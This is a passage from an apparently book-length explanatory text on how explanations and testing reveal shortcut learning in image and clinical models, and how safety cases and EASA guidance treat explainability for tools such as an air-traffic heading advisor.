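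To test the letters, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative patient and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As multiples of the odds, these changes are

$$e^{13.85} \approx 1{,}000{,}000, \qquad e^{-5.63} \approx \frac{1}{280}$$

If the model had given the first patient a 1 in 100,000 chance of having COVID-19, the new letters would have raised it to about 91 per cent.

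Pasting anything onto an X-ray might disturb a model, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the reported p-values, only four raised the negative patient's score by more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive patient's score by as much. In another test, moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the model's odds of a positive result by about 700.

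These figures show how strongly a cue can sway the model on particular images, but not how often it does so. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score that measures this. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, and $j$ is the answer that the cue suggests, the score is

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with the cue added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

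For the COVID-19 model, a developer would take the X-rays it classifies as negative, add the suspicious letters to each, and measure the share it then classifies as positive. In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues treat a score above 0.85 as reliance on the cue and one below 0.1 as no reliance.

Good results at an outside hospital would not have shown that the models relied on signs of disease. If more men than women were infected in both places, a model could do better than chance in both by detecting the patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues found that some differences in how patients were positioned occurred in both data sets. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease.

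DeGrave thought that few if any hospitals had used such models to treat patients, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). He and Janizek had found that changing the data made much more difference than changing the type of network. They told Physics World that, for future models, every participating hospital should supply both positive and negative cases, and clinicians should help identify likely shortcuts. They cautioned that these measures alone would not eliminate shortcuts.

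### Sorting thousands of heat maps

Janizek told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only after looking at many. Few people will study thousands of heat maps carefully, so software can sort them first. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs.

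Researchers compared a deep neural network with an older kind of image classifier, both of which recognised horses very well. On some photographs, the older classifier's heat map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's evidence for a horse became much weaker, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse. They likened this behaviour to that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

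The sorting method, spectral relevance analysis, measures how similar each heat map is to every other and looks for groups with strong similarities inside them and weak ones between them. In a basic version of the calculation, the similarities form a matrix $W$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row. The software then computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

If the maps fall into four groups with no similarity between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the software looks for a few very small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

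The analysis found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. In one, the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another they highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, they highlighted the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because it appears in a different place in each format. If its position had varied freely, it might not have formed a group.

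The analysis also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers' software padded the borders of pictures that weren't square. The padding on aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 types of object by hand, but the network's output changed considerably when they padded the borders differently. A domain expert could hardly have found the cause, because it was in the code that prepared the pictures.

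Somebody still has to decide which groups indicate faults. Relying on hurdles may be acceptable for sorting sports photographs, but it would be dangerous in a car that has to avoid a loose horse on a road.

### Interactive tools

A developer who has to write a new program for every question will probably ask fewer questions. Google's What-If Tool, released in 2018, puts many of these checks on one screen. A developer can change a single input and see the new output, find the most similar case that received a different answer, or divide the cases into subgroups and compare their error rates. For the heading tool, a developer could change one aircraft's climb rate, then check whether slow-climbing aircraft as a group have a higher error rate.

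explAIner, which Spinner and colleagues presented in 2019, adds explanation methods to TensorBoard, a program that developers already use to monitor training. It is meant to support the whole process of understanding a model, diagnosing a problem and refining the model. They tried it with nine people, which is enough to improve an interface but not to show that developers find more faults with it. *Gamut*, which describes an interactive display for generalised additive models, reports that professional data scientists asked to use it in their own work. As with clinicians, their enthusiasm doesn't show how well they would do with it.

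Developers can find shortcuts without a heat map by comparing a model's performance across subgroups. For example, a model may recognise collapsed lungs by the tubes used to treat them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large collections of chest X-rays fell when the researchers left out the images with tubes. An overall score would have hidden this drop, which matters because patients without a tube most need the diagnosis. The drop does not prove that the model relied on tubes, since untreated collapsed lungs may also be smaller and harder to see. Digitally removing the tube from an X-ray without changing the lung would distinguish the two explanations.

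### Do developers notice the faults?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for problems in a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had introduced common faults into the data, which came from the 1994 US census. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as happens when somebody fills in missing values carelessly. The model then gave people aged 38 an unusually high chance of earning more than $50,000.

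Six of the data scientists used the curves of a generalised additive model, and five used SHAP charts. Each answered questions that directed them to the affected features. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
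| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data too old for current use | 10 |
| Too few cases to work out how to improve the model | 8 |

The participants found an average of 2.5 problems each. They did best on the last two, which a data scientist could recognise mostly from general experience. For the four faults in the data, they succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", then decided that it made sense.

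Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared the most important. People who saw these nonsensical charts had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Overall, only 18.3 per cent gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2 per cent were neutral. About half did not understand what the scores in the charts represented, and hardly anyone could describe them accurately. More experienced people gave lower ratings.

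People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. Some of the researchers had helped develop the additive-model software, so an independent repetition would be useful. The study shows that a developer can see evidence of a fault and explain it away, but it had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts made data scientists better or worse at finding faults.

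In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the heat maps did better than the people who used them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. Even with no animal in the picture, the network could tell sky from bamboo 97 per cent of the time, so it had clearly learned to use the background as a shortcut. Heat maps from most of the methods tested highlighted the background.

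The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw the pictures, the predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the model. For the three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the second model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway.

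The predictions led the testers to firmly reject models trained on wrong labels. The maps would not have helped them much, because on the bird and dog pictures, maps from networks trained with the right and wrong label for an image had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know less about than dog breeds.

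### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A developer who suspects that a model relies on the letters on an X-ray can test for this. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues examined what happens when the developer has no such suspicion. The researchers trained models to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted one of three shortcuts in images of only one class: a hospital's initials, stripes or a blurred background.

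They tested heat maps, rankings of the most influential training images, and a method called TCAV, which tests whether a model is sensitive to a concept. For TCAV, the developer collects images with and without the concept, such as stripes. The software finds the direction $v$ that separates the two sets in the network's internal numbers $a(x)$. It then takes the images $X_j$ belonging to class $j$ and counts the share for which a small step in that direction raises the class's score $h_j$:

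$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_j : \nabla h_j(a(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\big|}{|X_j|}$$

The developer has to choose the concept, so nobody would test for stripes without first suspecting them.

Heat maps highlighted the initials when the researchers knew to include images that had them, but also when the model did not use them. The researchers compared gradient saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the initials. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for the model that used the shortcut and 0.56 for the sound model. For dogs, it was 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps wrongly suggested that the sound model relied slightly more on the initials. None of the heat-map methods worked well for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

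The researchers compared maps from faulty and sound models on images without the shortcut, and concluded that the maps would not alert a developer. That conclusion is open to question, because the gradient saliency maps did differ. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But a developer usually has one model and no sound copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. Software might well detect differences that a person looking at the maps would miss.

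Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
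|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw a heat map or TCAV scores were less enthusiastic about the shortcut model than people who saw no explanation, but they did not reject it. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave it a median rating below 3. Lists of influential training images produced the same lukewarm rating for sound and faulty models.

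*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) objects that studies often show people only cases that contain the fault. Real debugging is harder because developers must first find those cases. If a fault affects 20 of 10,000 cases and a developer examines 50 at random, the chance of seeing at least one affected case is about 10 per cent.

### Automating the search

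Developers can depend less on luck if they search the data for known kinds of shortcut before training the final model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models, called "detectives", that are each trained to detect a single property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If a sharpness detective can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it, a diagnostic model could use sharpness as a shortcut. This method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Heat maps display such cues badly because the cues have no particular location. However, a clean result rules out shortcuts only in the properties that the detectives were trained to detect.

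More recent methods search inside the trained network. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues extended Reveal2Revise, a procedure that finds suspicious concepts, locates the images that contain them, and retrains or adjusts the model to rely less on those concepts. They tested it on four medical data sets with both planted and naturally occurring shortcuts. SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues published the same year, links parts of a network to descriptions that a developer can search. A developer could search a skin cancer model for "ruler" or "hair" without first collecting example images. Both methods reduce the work of finding suspicious concepts, but a person still has to judge whether a concept is medically valid. The software's label for part of a network may also be wrong, so a developer would still need to add or remove the ruler in images and measure the change.

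A team can test how well it finds faults by planting one. One developer could train a copy of the heading tool on altered recordings in which, say, the second aircraft's altitude always ends in an odd digit when the correct turn is to the left. That developer would confirm by experiment that the copy uses the odd digits, then give it to colleagues along with several copies without the fault, without telling them what to look for. If they approve the faulty copy, their approval of the real tool is weak evidence that it has no similar fault.

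## What can an explanation prove in a safety case?

Suppose the team behind the heading tool has planted faults, run experiments on the inputs and asked controllers to review hundreds of proposals. An assessor still has to decide whether the results justify putting the tool into use. A safety case helps by setting out the team's claims and why the results support them.

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "In clear weather, the tool's proposals keep aircraft at least the minimum distance apart." The evidence might be 10,000 simulated conflicts without a loss of separation. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and here it has to justify the assumption that simulated pilots respond enough like real ones. An assessor who accepts every simulation result can still reject the claim if nobody has checked how quickly real pilots turn.

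An explanation is one kind of evidence, and its value depends on the claim it is used to support. A heat map that highlights a hospital's initials on an X-ray is a good reason to investigate the model, but one that highlights the lung is a much weaker reason to approve it, because heat maps can be vague or wrong.

### How AMLAS builds the argument

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), gives a method for building a safety case around a learned model. It divides the work into six stages and supplies a template for the argument at each one.

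The team begins with the hazards of the whole system and works out what the model has to do to control them. For a cancer-screening model, this depends partly on how closely an independent clinician checks its output, and the team has to allow for clinicians who defer to software. The team then turns these needs into measurable requirements. For example, if a car has to locate pedestrians correctly when it is 50 metres from a crossing, its model might have to place each pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position in every frame, across the expected range of lighting. Domain experts then judge whether a model that met these requirements would make the system safe. A demand that the model be interpretable counts as a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome.

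The next step is to check the data. If a model has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. A systematic check may find that the collection has no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team must then find such pictures or justify doing without them. It also needs verification data, which people collect by looking for realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers never see these data, because they could then fix the individual examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

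After the developers build and test the model, an independent team tests it on the hidden data. In the last stage, engineers install the model in the complete system, test it there and log its errors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. AMLAS produces 34 documents and data sets, most of them ordinary engineering records such as requirements, logs and test results.

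AMLAS covers only the model. Its top claim depends on the safety requirements from the wider system being correct, which a separate safety case has to justify. Teams easily neglect this part. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects that a York research programme had supported, in fields from medicine to mining. Only one, on AI for ambulance services, had used a method for understanding the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed people to find out how staff, tasks, equipment and organisation affect one another. Another project called its framework "human-centred" because it predicted whether a driver could take back control of a car in time. Preston and colleagues disagree with that description, because the framework covers only one interaction between a person and a machine and leaves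 out the rest of the work.

### Where explanations fit

In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) ask who needs an explanation, of what, and when. Some of the explanations they want have to come from people: whoever chose the training data should be able to say why they chose it and whether, for example, road pictures cover every type of junction in the country. Software can help check the data by finding the training examples that most influenced a model. If the heading tool makes a bad proposal and the most influential examples all come from the same week, a developer can find out what was unusual about that week.

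Explanations can reveal differences between trained networks that their performance scores don't show. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The first was right 86.5 per cent of the time and the second 87.1 per cent. A feature-attribution method gave age, gender and ethnicity almost no importance in the first network, but gave age and gender more importance in the second. The first network also relied more on measurements that clinicians would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths.

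A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have had little reason to prefer one network over the other. The charts give the regulator a reason to ask the developers about fairness, which they could check by comparing error rates for men and women. But the charts do not establish that the first network is fairer because, as McDermid and colleagues acknowledge, other measurements can act as proxies for age or gender. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) builds a safety argument for a ventilator model claim by claim, and concludes that explanations are useful but cannot assure safety alone.

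Explanations for the user need a different kind of evidence. If a safety case claims that clinicians will catch the model's errors because they can see its reasons, it needs evidence from tests with clinicians. Jia and colleagues observe that regulators often view advisory tools as low-risk because a human makes the final decision. This makes the clinician the safeguard, yet developers often leave clinicians out of the tests. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased advice, so an assessor should not assume that explanations will help clinicians catch errors. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explanations part of the British health service's safety process, but the study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether clinicians would catch more errors.

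Investigators need explanations after something has gone wrong. Suppose the heading tool proposed a turn towards another aircraft. Investigators could rerun the case and find that the proposal changes when they correct the wind reading. They would then check whether the safety case had assumed a working wind feed. They can rerun the case only if the operator has stored the inputs and the exact version of the model.

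McDermid and colleagues also distinguish describing a decision from justifying it. A feature attribution may show investigators that the tool gave little weight to the other aircraft's climb rate, but not whether anyone had a good reason to approve a tool that did so. The people who approved it are responsible for justifying that approval.

### The sepsis case

The York method has had a demanding test in intensive care. More than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020). Doctors give them fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but still debate the right balance. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, an experimental program that recommends doses of both. They trained it on hospital records by reinforcement learning, with a reward if the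 patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to this program in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. No agreed standard of correct treatment exists, so they used expert opinion and published research to define four decisions that are plainly dangerous. The table shows how often patients in the records were exposed to each danger and how often their doctors made that decision.

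| Dangerous decision | Records with a patient at risk | Doctors decided this way |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressors, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressors, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 3% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, despite signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

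Across 984,269 records, doctors made one of these dangerous decisions 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty for each one, which reduced its total to 18,929, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors made.

The retrained program did better, but in nearly one record in 50 it still recommended something its own developers had defined as dangerous. Since a few measurements and doses define each danger, ordinary software could check every recommendation and stop the dangerous ones. AMLAS allows for such backups when a team sets the model's requirements. Blocking every such recommendation might harm some patients, because a brain injury, for instance, can call for high blood pressure. A warning to the clinician may be safer.

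In this case, Festor and colleagues used SHAP to find out what distinguished the patients for whom doctors had made dangerous decisions, not to explain the AI Clinician's own recommendations. Doctors had more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients whose organs were working relatively well. They may have done so deliberately, and if so, some of the decisions classed as dangerous were reasonable. The explanation therefore raised a doubt about the safety requirement that the team had trained the program to meet.

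No explanation can show the effect of something missing from the records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* (2021) gives the example of fluid lost in ways that hospitals cannot record electronically. This gap might lead a program to recommend more fluid for a patient when the clinician can see that the patient already has too much. A chart of the program's reasons would list only the recorded measurements, which might all look sensible.

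Experts' disagreement with the program is also hard to interpret. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) points out that a program meant to improve on current care must sometimes recommend treatments that doctors would not have chosen. A strange recommendation may be a mistake or a better treatment, and the doctor at the bedside has to tell which. Tests on old records cannot settle this, because nobody knows how those patients would have fared under the program's advice. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, most of the evidence on using AI to guide fluid treatment in sepsis still came from such tests as of May 2026.

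### "The model does not rely on hospital markings"

A narrower claim makes it easier to see what each kind of evidence is worth. Suppose developers train a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 40 per cent of the X-rays from hospital A and 5 per cent of those from hospital B. Each hospital prints its initials in a corner of the image. On 1,000 X-rays from each hospital, a model that read only the initials and rated every patient at A as higher risk would achieve an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The COVID-19 models exploited differences between collections in a similar way.

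The developers claim that "the model does not rely on hospital markings". Nobody can test this claim until the developers say which markings they mean and how much influence counts as reliance. A testable version would be: "At hospitals A and B, with the current scanners, the model's answer changes on fewer than 1 in 200 X-rays when the listed markings are replaced with the other hospital's."

Heat maps help complete the list. Reviewers look at maps for a random set of X-rays and a separate set the model got wrong, and note anything highlighted outside the lungs. If they see a bright spot over a strip of tape, they add tape to the list. If they see nothing suspicious, the claim gains only a little support, because a map can miss a cue that the model uses. Fidelity tests on this model would reduce that doubt but not remove it.

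Removal tests provide direct evidence about the claim. The developers cover the markings with plausible background, swap A's and B's markings, and make similar changes to random patches of the same size for comparison. If the swap changes the answer on 3 of 2,000 randomly chosen X-rays, and changing a random patch does so on 2, the result supports the claim, provided that the editing leaves no visible traces that the model might respond to.

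The model could still be using the hospital as a shortcut. If A's scanner produces higher contrast than B's, the model can recognise the hospital from the contrast and ignore the swapped initials. The claim about markings would then be true, but an assessor who concluded from it that the model had learned the signs of pneumonia would be wrong. Scoring the model on each hospital separately is a good check. All of A's images carry the same initials and come from the same scanner, so a model that recognises only the hospital would score 0.5 there.

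Outside data help test for cues that nobody has listed. If the model also does well at a third hospital, whatever it uses works there too. That could still be a shortcut common to all three hospitals, such as a label on X-rays taken at the bedside, which can predict pneumonia because patients too ill to be moved are more likely to have it. A poor result would also be ambiguous, as it was at first for the COVID-19 models.

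Even if all these results are good, the argument depends on the assumptions that the list of markings is complete, that edited images resemble real ones, and that neither the model nor the hospitals' equipment will change. Someone has to be responsible for checking that each assumption still holds. If hospital B buys a new scanner that prints the date in a different corner, the developers have to repeat the removal test.

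### What 300 clean cases can show

Reviewers often look at a few hundred cases, find nothing wrong and conclude that the model is sound. How much this supports a claim about safety can be calculated. Suppose a fault affects a share $p$ of cases, and a reviewer who meets it notices it with probability $d$. The chance of finding nothing in $n$ randomly chosen cases is $(1-dp)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the fault's frequency is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

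$$p = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d} \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

If experts review 300 cases, find no fault and would have noticed any, they can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. If they notice only half of the faults they meet, that limit rises to about 2 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 fault-free cases, even with perfect detection. At five minutes a case, reviewing them would take one controller 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work.

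Explanations affect this calculation only by changing $d$. A display that raised detection from half of the faults to all of them would halve the bound, from 2 to 1 per cent. Better explanations alone therefore cannot bring the bound from a review of 300 cases anywhere near 1 in 100,000. They make the most difference when the model gives a right answer for a bad reason. Without an explanation, reviewers may have almost no chance of noticing such a fault, and then 300 clean cases set no useful limit on how often it occurs. A team that plants faults can estimate $d$ from the share its reviewers find, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

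The bound holds only if the cases are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the tool. If a developer picks 300 conflicts from quiet mornings, a clean result is no evidence of how the tool behaves in storms. 300 conflicts from the same three afternoons are also not 300 independent cases, because they share weather and traffic. If the developers fix the problems that reviewers find, they need new cases to test the new model, because the fixes may work only on the original 300. This is one reason why AMLAS keeps its verification data hidden.

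Targeted tests are much more efficient than random reviews at finding faults. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conflicts involves both a thunderstorm and a slow climb, and the heading tool fails in one in ten of these, making the overall failure rate 1 in 10,000. A random review of 300 conflicts has about a 3 per cent chance of including a failure, while a test of 50 conflicts with both conditions has a 99.5 per cent chance. An explanation in which climb rate has surprisingly little weight during storms could lead the team to test those conflicts.

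A targeted test that finds no faults can put an upper limit on how much the dangerous group adds to the overall fault rate, but not on the overall rate itself, because it leaves out the other 999 conflicts in every 1,000. Suppose the team reviews 300 randomly chosen conflicts from the group and finds no faults, using a review that would detect any fault present. The fault rate within the group is then at most about 1 per cent, so the group adds at most about 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate, as long as storms do not become more common.

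### Should testing come before explanation?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that a doctor cannot safely judge a single prediction by its explanation. A heat map may highlight an area of a chest scan that contains a cloudy patch from an infection, the edge of the heart and a scanner artefact. The doctor is likely to assume that the model used the patch, because a doctor would. The explanation may also be wrong when the prediction is right, so an odd heat map is not a reliable sign of a wrong prediction.

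Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on rigorous testing than on explanations, using data from the developers' own hospital and from elsewhere, because testing directly measures whether the model works. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore oppose making explanations a condition for using a model in patient care, though they accept that explanation methods can help developers and auditors examine a model as a whole. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) adds that the case for explanations often assumes clinicians have the technical and quantitative expertise to question a model.

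The usual reply is that testing cannot cover every condition. Varying just three properties of a road sign's surroundings produced thousands of combinations, and real traffic varies in many more ways. Testers also check only the variations they think of, and their data may contain the same fault as the training data, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. People found that fault by reading what the model had learned. McDermid and colleagues doubt that machine learning will ever be assured as rigorously as conventional software, and think explanations may therefore come to play a larger part.

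The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The asthma rule described the whole model, and the physicians had time to think about it, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to relying on explanations of single cases during care. When explanation and testing compete for time and money, testing should take priority, because a model with almost any error rate can have a convincing explanation.

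Explanations are still important before approval. If heat maps for the pneumonia model keep highlighting the corner of the image, the developers should run the removal test before any doctor uses the model, even if its accuracy is excellent. But if the model fails at the third hospital, the assessor should reject it for use there, even if the maps always highlight the lungs.

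## What do certifiers and regulators require?

Regulators, not the assessor, set the standard of proof for the heading tool. Most of their rules date from when people wrote all safety-critical software line by line. Aviation regulators have written the most detailed guidance on learned models, but medical regulators have authorised far more of these models for use.

### Tracing code to requirements

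Developers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States. A closely related standard covers ground systems for air traffic control. Engineers write down what the software has to do, break each requirement into smaller ones, write the code, and record which lines implement which requirement. An assessor can then check why any line is there. If a line traces to no requirement, it may do something nobody intended, so the engineers have to justify or remove it.

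Suppose a conventional program must display a warning when two aircraft will pass within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The code needs one decision with two conditions. For the most critical software, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests. Two aircraft that will pass 4.9 miles and 900 feet apart should trigger the warning, but pairs at 5.1 miles and 900 feet, or at 4.9 miles and 1,100 feet, should not.

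A neural network doing the same job would consist largely of loops that multiply and add numbers. One test with a single pair of aircraft would run nearly every line, bringing code coverage close to 100 per cent. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. They can still trace the software around the network, such as the code that reads the radar data, to its requirements.

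### EASA's levels of AI

EASA set out its approach to this problem in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance rather than law, and following it does not guarantee approval. It divides each of EASA's Levels 1 to 3 into two sublevels.

At Level 1A, a system improves what a person perceives. One of EASA's examples is software that analyses climb profiles for a tool that checks climbs for conflicts. At Level 1B, a system helps a person choose what to do, for instance by suggesting the order of aircraft on final approach. At both levels, the person makes and carries out every decision.

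A Level 2A system can act by itself on tasks allocated in advance, to help a person reach their own goal. A Level 2B system shares a goal with the person, and the two can redistribute tasks as they go. At both levels, the person oversees the system and can override it. A human safeguards a Level 3A system from a distance. Nobody supervises a Level 3B system, such as one that controls a whole sector alone.

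The heading tool belongs at Level 1B because the controller issues every instruction. EASA wants specific explanations for users from that level upwards. If the tool only marked converging aircraft, it would probably be at Level 1A, where EASA considers the existing rules on screen design sufficient.

The paper also sorts systems by how much harm a failure could do. EASA will at first accept supervised learning only outside the most critical categories, which for air traffic software are the top two of four software assurance levels. It limits unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels, to the lowest category.

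It is not obvious how critical the heading tool would be judged to be. A bad heading could lead to a collision if nobody caught it, so the judgement depends largely on how often the safety assessment assumes that controllers will catch one. If it assumes that they nearly always do, the tool looks less critical and may become eligible for approval. People have followed bad advice in experiments, so an assessor has good reason to ask for evidence behind that assumption.

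### Learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance in place of tracing code, to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the model performs well enough on new data and under difficult conditions. Engineers still trace requirements at the level of the whole system, but inside the model they have to justify the data and the training instead.

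The developers first describe who will use the tool, for which tasks, and in what conditions. EASA calls the whole system's operating conditions the operational domain. The developers then write a more detailed version, called the operational design domain, for the part that contains the model. For the heading tool, this might list the sector, the aircraft types, heights from 25,000 to 41,000 feet, and winds up to 120 knots. It should also record which values occur together, because an aircraft's possible speeds depend on its height.

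This description determines which data the developers need. They check that their recordings cover the listed conditions, train the model, and test how well it performs on traffic that was not in its training data. They then turn the trained model into the software that will run in the control centre and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour, for example by rounding its numbers. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA draws this process as a W, with one V for the data and training and another for the implementation.

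*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, reports that EASA calls the operational domains a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor who cannot trace a heading to a requirement can at least check whether the traffic was of a kind the developers had declared and tested. This is a weaker guarantee because a declared domain specifies only the conditions in which the model is supposed to give the right answer, whereas a requirement for conventional code specifies the answer itself.

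### Explanations for engineers and for controllers

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how a system produces its results. It separates two groups with different needs. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want detail about the model's inner workings and have time to study it, while controllers and pilots need information that fits their current task.

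The paper sets out numbered objectives on explainability. The table quotes from seven of them and gives a possible application of each to the heading tool.

| Objective | Mainly for | EASA's wording | Heading tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-02 | Developers, certifiers, investigators | "characterise the need for explainability" | Certifiers need to know whether the time of day affects turns |
| EXP-03 | The same | "identify and document the methods" | State which attribution method and which experiments the team used |
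| EXP-05 | The same | "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries" | Detect winds above 120 knots |
| EXP-09 | Mostly investigators | "record operational data that is necessary to explain, post operations, the behaviour" | Store the traffic, the proposal and the controller's response |
| EXP-11 | Controllers | "in a clear and unambiguous form" | Draw the two predicted paths |
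| EXP-12 | Controllers | "can use the explanation to assess the appropriateness of the decision" | Mark the smallest distance between the paths |
| EXP-13 | Controllers | "define the level of abstraction of the explanations" | Show less detail when a conflict is a minute away |

The monitoring in EXP-05 covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. For example, every aircraft on a stormy afternoon may be within the speeds and heights permitted by the operational design domain (ODD), but if the share swerving around thunderstorms rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the traffic no longer resembles what the developers tested.

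EXP-03 does not prescribe an explanation method. For image models, EASA suggests saliency maps, simple local approximations such as LIME, and displays of what a network's filters respond to, but only as illustrations. An applicant could therefore document a method that failed Adebayo's randomisation tests and still appear to meet the objective. Under EXP-02, explanations should help to find bias and to show that the model has no unintended behaviour. A method that failed those tests can hardly do this, so EXP-02 gives an assessor a better basis for objecting.

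EXP-12 is the most demanding of the objectives for users in the table. A controller may find an explanation clear and still be unable to tell from it whether a 15-degree turn is safe. An assessor could check this by including bad proposals in a simulation.

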